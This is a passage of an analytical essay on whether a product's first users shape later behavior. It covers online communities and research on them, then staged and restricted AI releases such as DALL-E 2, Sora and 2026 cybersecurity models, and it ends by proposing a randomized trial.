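It's harder to say what would have happened with other founders. These journalists and programmers were well connected before they joined, and some might have started a magazine together anyway. People in the Bay Area's computer industry also changed jobs every two or three years, so they needed somewhere to meet future employers and clients, no matter who opened it. The managers' plans also partly failed. They had expected to rely mainly on business users, but fans of the Grateful Dead, a rock band, became a main source of income for several years.

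### What founders want and what they get

Kairam and Foote (2024) studied a larger sample of founders, which gives some idea of which ones attract a following. In *How Founder Motivations, Goals, and Actions Influence Early Trajectories of Online Communities*, they surveyed 951 people a week after each had created a subreddit, then counted the visitors and contributors each subreddit had attracted by its 28th day.

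Founders who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of interest in the topic had 124 percent more visitors and 46 percent more contributors. Those who scored one point higher on desire for self-promotion had 32 percent more visitors but 15 percent fewer contributors. Founders who measured success mainly by quality, such as good information or lively discussion, had 59 percent fewer visitors but 75 percent more contributors than those who measured it mainly by size. Communities whose founders planned to regulate members' behavior grew neither faster nor slower than the rest.

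A company that wanted people who take part could therefore pick the wrong first users if it judged them by the traffic they brought in. But these findings are correlations. Someone excited about a popular new game will probably attract more people than someone with a dull subject, and the reason may be the game rather than the founder's excitement. Only 3.3 percent of the founders contacted completed the survey, and Kairam and Foote think they missed many who created a subreddit without caring much about it. They measured growth, so their results don't show whether a founder's attitudes affected how members treated one another, or whether any effect lasted beyond the first month.

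### Posting the rules

The best field evidence on shaping newcomers' conduct comes from r/science, Reddit's main forum for discussing research, which had 13.5 million subscribers in 2016. Matias (2016) ran a 29-day experiment with the forum's moderators, reported in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*. Software posted a short message at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The message, quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, welcomed readers, said that moderators would remove jokes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice, and mentioned that the forum had 1,200 moderators. The moderators changed their display so that they couldn't tell which discussions had the message.

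The trial covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by people who had not commented there before. Without the message, a newcomer's comment had about a 52.5 percent chance of following the rules, judged by whether moderators let it stay. The message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70 percent on average, which is evidence against the worry that strict rules frighten people away.

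Those two effects change the moderators' workload in opposite directions. If a discussion would have drawn 100 comments from newcomers without the message, moderators would have removed about 48 of them. With the message it would draw 170, and if 61 percent followed the rules, moderators would remove about 66. They would have more work even though a larger share of comments followed the rules. Matias also notes that the total number of removals may have risen.

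The extra comments make the improvement hard to interpret. The message may have persuaded people to behave better, or it may have encouraged comments from careful people who would otherwise have kept quiet. The software recorded only people who commented, so its data can't separate these two effects, though a developer might be happy with either.

The experiment also provides little evidence about durability, because the message was present in every discussion where it had an effect. Nobody tested whether newcomers who had seen it kept following the rules in discussions without it, or whether people who learned from those newcomers did. r/science was also already a large forum with many moderators, whereas a new community could post the same message but might have nobody to enforce the rules.

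### Examples that other users can see

Newcomers also take cues from existing comments. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017), Justin Cheng and colleagues had 667 people take an easy or a hard quiz and then comment on a news article. The discussion opened with either three hostile comments or three neutral ones. The hostile comments raised the share of people who wrote something hostile or disruptive from 35 to 47 percent after the easy quiz, and from 49 to 68 percent after the hard quiz, which had put people in a bad mood.

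People can imitate good examples too. Abhay Sukumaran and colleagues found in 2011 that people wrote longer and more relevant comments after seeing thoughtful ones. Both studies measured imitation within a single session, so they show how an early example could start a habit, but not that the habit would last.

Midjourney, an image generator that opened to the public in 2022, made examples from other users part of the product. Users typed their requests in shared Discord rooms, where everyone present could see each request and the resulting pictures. Privacy was available only for an extra fee. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told *The Verge* that year that a person using the tool alone might ask for a dog, while in a group someone else would then ask for a space dog and another person for an Aztec space dog.

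Holz's remark shows that the company meant to influence what people made. In the public rooms, newcomers could learn from others how to phrase requests, and anyone who asked for something vile risked other users' disapproval. But no study has compared users of these rooms with similar users who worked in private, and Midjourney also blocked certain words and banned people, so it's unclear how much working in public affected what people made.

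A public design seems to spread whatever the first visible users do, if the software allows it. Grok's public replies on X showed that visibility alone doesn't improve conduct. A public design will help a developer who already has good examples and enforces some limits, but may make things worse for one without either.

### Who got AI models first

AI developers have held back many releases, usually to limit or delay harm. The table gives the main aim of each step, as far as it is clear from the company's statements and terms. The last row covers a rule for all users rather than a release.

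| Product or rule | Who it covered first | Main aim | Published evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Developers whose plans OpenAI had reviewed | Limit harm | Kinds of misuse that occurred |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | People admitted from a waitlist | Limit and delay harm | Share of images that broke the rules |
| Midjourney, 2022 | Users of shared chat rooms | Shape use | None known |
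| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Researchers, for 12 days | Delay harm | None known |
| Sora, 2024 | Safety testers and about 300 artists | Get feedback | None known |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 50 organizations | Delay harm, help defenders | Number of security flaws found |
| OpenAI's security models, 2026 | Verified security workers | Limit harm, help defenders | Flaws fixed with a related tool |
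| Anthropic's rule on abuse of its models, 2026 | All users | Set a standard of conduct | None known |

No entry in the last column shows whether seeding works, because none compares groups of later users who followed different kinds of first users.

Of these attempts, the release of DALL-E 2 came closest to producing useful data. In May 2022 OpenAI reported that the first users had made over three million images. Its software had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the images people downloaded or shared, and reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those flags as violations, which is fewer than about 15 violations per 100,000 images downloaded or shared. The rate may have been low because the waitlist kept out troublemakers, because the filters stopped them, or because users who had waited weeks for an account were afraid to lose it. OpenAI dropped the waitlist that September and didn't publish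 a comparable figure for people who joined later.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to researchers on August 10, 2022, and to the public on August 22. Twelve days was long enough for researchers to report an obvious defect but hardly enough for a community to form habits. Copies of the model had also reached 4chan before the public release.

OpenAI gave artists early access to Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions. On November 26, 2024, some of them put up a page on Hugging Face that let anybody use the model through their access. In an open letter, they complained that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing and publicity for a rich company and had to get OpenAI's approval before sharing any video. They said they weren't against AI as a tool for art. OpenAI said that taking part was voluntary. It suspended the early access within about three hours and released Sora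 to paying customers two weeks later.

The artists had seemed like good choices, since they were skilled and interested in the technology. But they objected to being expected to show what Sora could do while having little say over it. The WELL's managers had at least told their first users that they would help design the system.

### Restricted models for computer security

The most ambitious attempts to choose first users came in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding security flaws. That skill helps both defenders and attackers. In April, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

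These organizations were to use the model for defensive work, such as checking their own programs and widely shared open-source ones. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which the organizations would pay. They would share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Project Glasswing's stated purpose was to give defenders a head start before other companies had similar models, but by June it had widened. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more participants, said the project should "spur institutions toward operating norms" suited to cheap and powerful hacking tools, and that other organizations should copy the participants' methods. This is seeding in the full sense, because Anthropic hoped the first users' way of working would spread to people it hadn't chosen.

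The evidence so far concerns the head start. The first partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious or critical. Many were probably beyond the reach of earlier tools, but nobody can say how many without a similar group that had to wait for access. Anthropic describes checking, reporting and repairing the flaws as the bottleneck. No one has reported whether organizations outside the project adopted its members' methods.

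One week after the April announcement, OpenAI took a broader approach by opening its program for security workers to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It had started the program in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). People who passed the strictest checks could now get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that identity checks and objective criteria should determine who gets access.

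The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. In August, OpenAI split its program into a tier for defensive work and another that also covers offensive work (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). In November, it limited the stronger GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers at first because it feared how attackers might use the model (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

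Anthropic, meanwhile, let more people apply. Its current model for this work, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, without some of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organizations and individuals | Analyzing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | None by default |
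| Red Team | Organizations | Authorized practice attacks and building tools for them | 75 |
| Specialized | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | Practice attacks on systems such as power grids | 25 |

An individual must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own attack-testing team must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. Anthropic usually keeps records of use, forbids extortion and mass destruction of data at every level, and can withdraw access.

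These terms mostly limit harm, and any norms they enforce are older than the models. Security testers were already supposed to get permission before attacking a system and to report flaws privately, and the program selects people who can prove they work this way. If Mythos users behave well, the profession's habits and the company's monitoring could each plausibly explain it.

Anthropic's rule on how people treat its models is closer to an attempt to create a norm. Since November 12 it has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them. *Business Standard* reported in October that the rule covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The rule came more than three years after Claude's release, too late to shape that chatbot's first users, but ideas about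 how to treat AI systems are still unsettled. Hardly any user will break it. Its main effect may be to let the rest know that the company disapproves of such behavior, and no published study has measured whether that changes anything.

### Whether the effect survives general release

Restricted access usually ends, or at least stops mattering much. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the public release of Fable 5 on June 9, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement. Fable 5 was, with added protections, the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

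Project Glasswing had about 200 participants by June, and Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals to eventually need such tools. In the copying model, that roughly thousandfold growth would halve the founders' influence even if nine in ten newcomers copied existing users, and nearly eliminate it if only half did.

Defenders of staged release can reply that some benefits don't depend on later users copying the first ones. A repaired flaw stays repaired no matter who uses the model next, and a filter that the company improved because of its testers' findings stays improved. This is a good argument for delay, and the Glasswing partners' results support it. It doesn't support the case for seeding a culture, which would require a way to pass on the first users' habits, such as a written procedure that each new organization has to accept.

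### Leaks and copies

A small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restrictions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They belonged to a private online forum. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked details of the company's past practices to guess where the model was, Fortune (2026) reported. About two weeks later they still had access, though they had apparently not used the model for attacks.

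A leak of this kind is less serious than a leak of the model's weights. Meta gave its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks anyone could download a copy that Meta could not recall. OpenAI could close the Sora page in an afternoon because the model had never left its servers, though a company can cut off only the users it notices.

Competitors can make a restriction irrelevant even if the restricted model never leaks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The first users of those models could be very different people. Selecting one product's users can influence a whole technology only if their habits spread to other products. The history of Stable Diffusion suggests that people who dislike a product's limits gather around another one instead.

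### Resentment and privilege

Keeping people out may also turn them against the product, as it did some of the delayed early adopters in the MIT bitcoin experiment. Those students got no explanation, so a company that explains the delay and gives a date for access might avoid some of the damage. It can also offer a safer version in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Fable. That doesn't satisfy everyone. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) describes complaints from security workers that public models refuse legitimate requests. Letting enthusiasts in doesn't guarantee goodwill either, since the Sora protest came from people who already had access.

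Selection can also be unfair to those left out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with the best model can find flaws that its competitors can't, and sell the results. The AI company also gains, because restricting access lets it charge for a model it considers too dangerous to sell openly.

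Both developers have partly addressed this problem. Public criteria are fairer than private lobbying, and Anthropic now accepts individual researchers at its lowest access level and aims to decide within two days. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also offers $35 million in credits to organizations that help volunteers secure open-source software. But the higher levels require certificates, test reports or a year-old business registration, which established firms can supply more easily. Governments can also change who has access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* recounts that the United States ordered the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 in the summer, and that it later restored access for a set of American organizations with official approval.

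### A trial that a developer could run

A company with a waitlist could run a fairly inexpensive trial to find out whether its first users have a lasting effect on the product's norms and uses. The trial would suit a product with many shared spaces, such as an image generator whose users work in separate public rooms.

The company would first sort its waitlist into applicants it would have hand-picked and everyone else. For each room, it would choose one of the two groups by lottery and draw 30 founders from it at random. Founders in every room would get instructions for using the software when they arrived, and a second lottery would pick half of the rooms to also get a short statement of the rules with examples of good work. Filters and enforcement would be the same in every room, so that the experiment didn't put anyone in extra danger.

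A month later, the company would randomly assign 100 new people to each room and give them only the basic instructions. It would then move the founders elsewhere and admit another 100 people who had never met them. This last group tests whether the founders' influence lasts after they leave. If the rooms differ only while the founders are present, their influence was temporary.

Reviewers who don't know how a room began would judge a random sample of requests. The company would also survey newcomers about what they think other members do and approve of. As far as possible, it should count the results of everyone it assigned to a room, including those who leave, because otherwise a strict room could look successful just by driving people away. It should not retrain the model during the trial, since that would change every room.

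The number of rooms depends on how much members of a room resemble one another. Suppose 20 percent of later users break a rule in their first month, and the company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 15 percent. If people behaved independently, it would need about 900 in each half of the trial. For users in rooms, it has to multiply this by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of later users per room and ρ is the share of the variation in conduct that lies between rooms instead of within them. With 100 users per room and ρ at 0.05, the factor is 5.95. Each half then needs about 5,400 users, or 54 rooms, which makes 108 rooms altogether. The same rooms can test both lotteries, with 27 for each combination of founders and welcome. They would need 3,240 founders. OpenAI planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week from DALL-E 2's waitlist in the spring of 2022, so it could have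 filled the founding places in under four weeks.

*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* describes a small experiment in which researchers created six subreddits and randomly assigned people to them for four weeks. The researchers emphasized civility in two subreddits, paid people to take part in two others, and did neither in the remaining two. With only two groups per condition, one unusually quarrelsome member could distort the result, and no second generation of users arrived.

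Small groups may also go quiet before any habits form. *Adding an Online Community to an Internet-Mediated Walking Program. Part 2* (Resnick, Janney and colleagues, 2010) describes a forum built for people who had signed up for a walking program, not a forum. The researchers found that it helped to recruit members within a short period and to offer few places to talk. A developer should therefore fill each group quickly.

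The trial has two weaknesses that more care wouldn't remove. Users would exchange ideas on other sites, which would make the rooms more alike and hide part of any founder effect. Serious misuse is also too rare to study this way. To detect a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 percent of users, each half of the trial would need about 39,000 people, even before adjusting for the grouping of users into rooms.

Anthropic says demand has slowed its reviews for Red Team access. When more organizations qualify than it can admit at once, it has to admit them in some order. If it chose that order at random, it could compare how quickly the early and late ones repaired their software, and whether their suppliers and customers began to work the same way. This lottery would include only organizations that had qualified, since it would be reckless to give a hacking model to anyone who asked.
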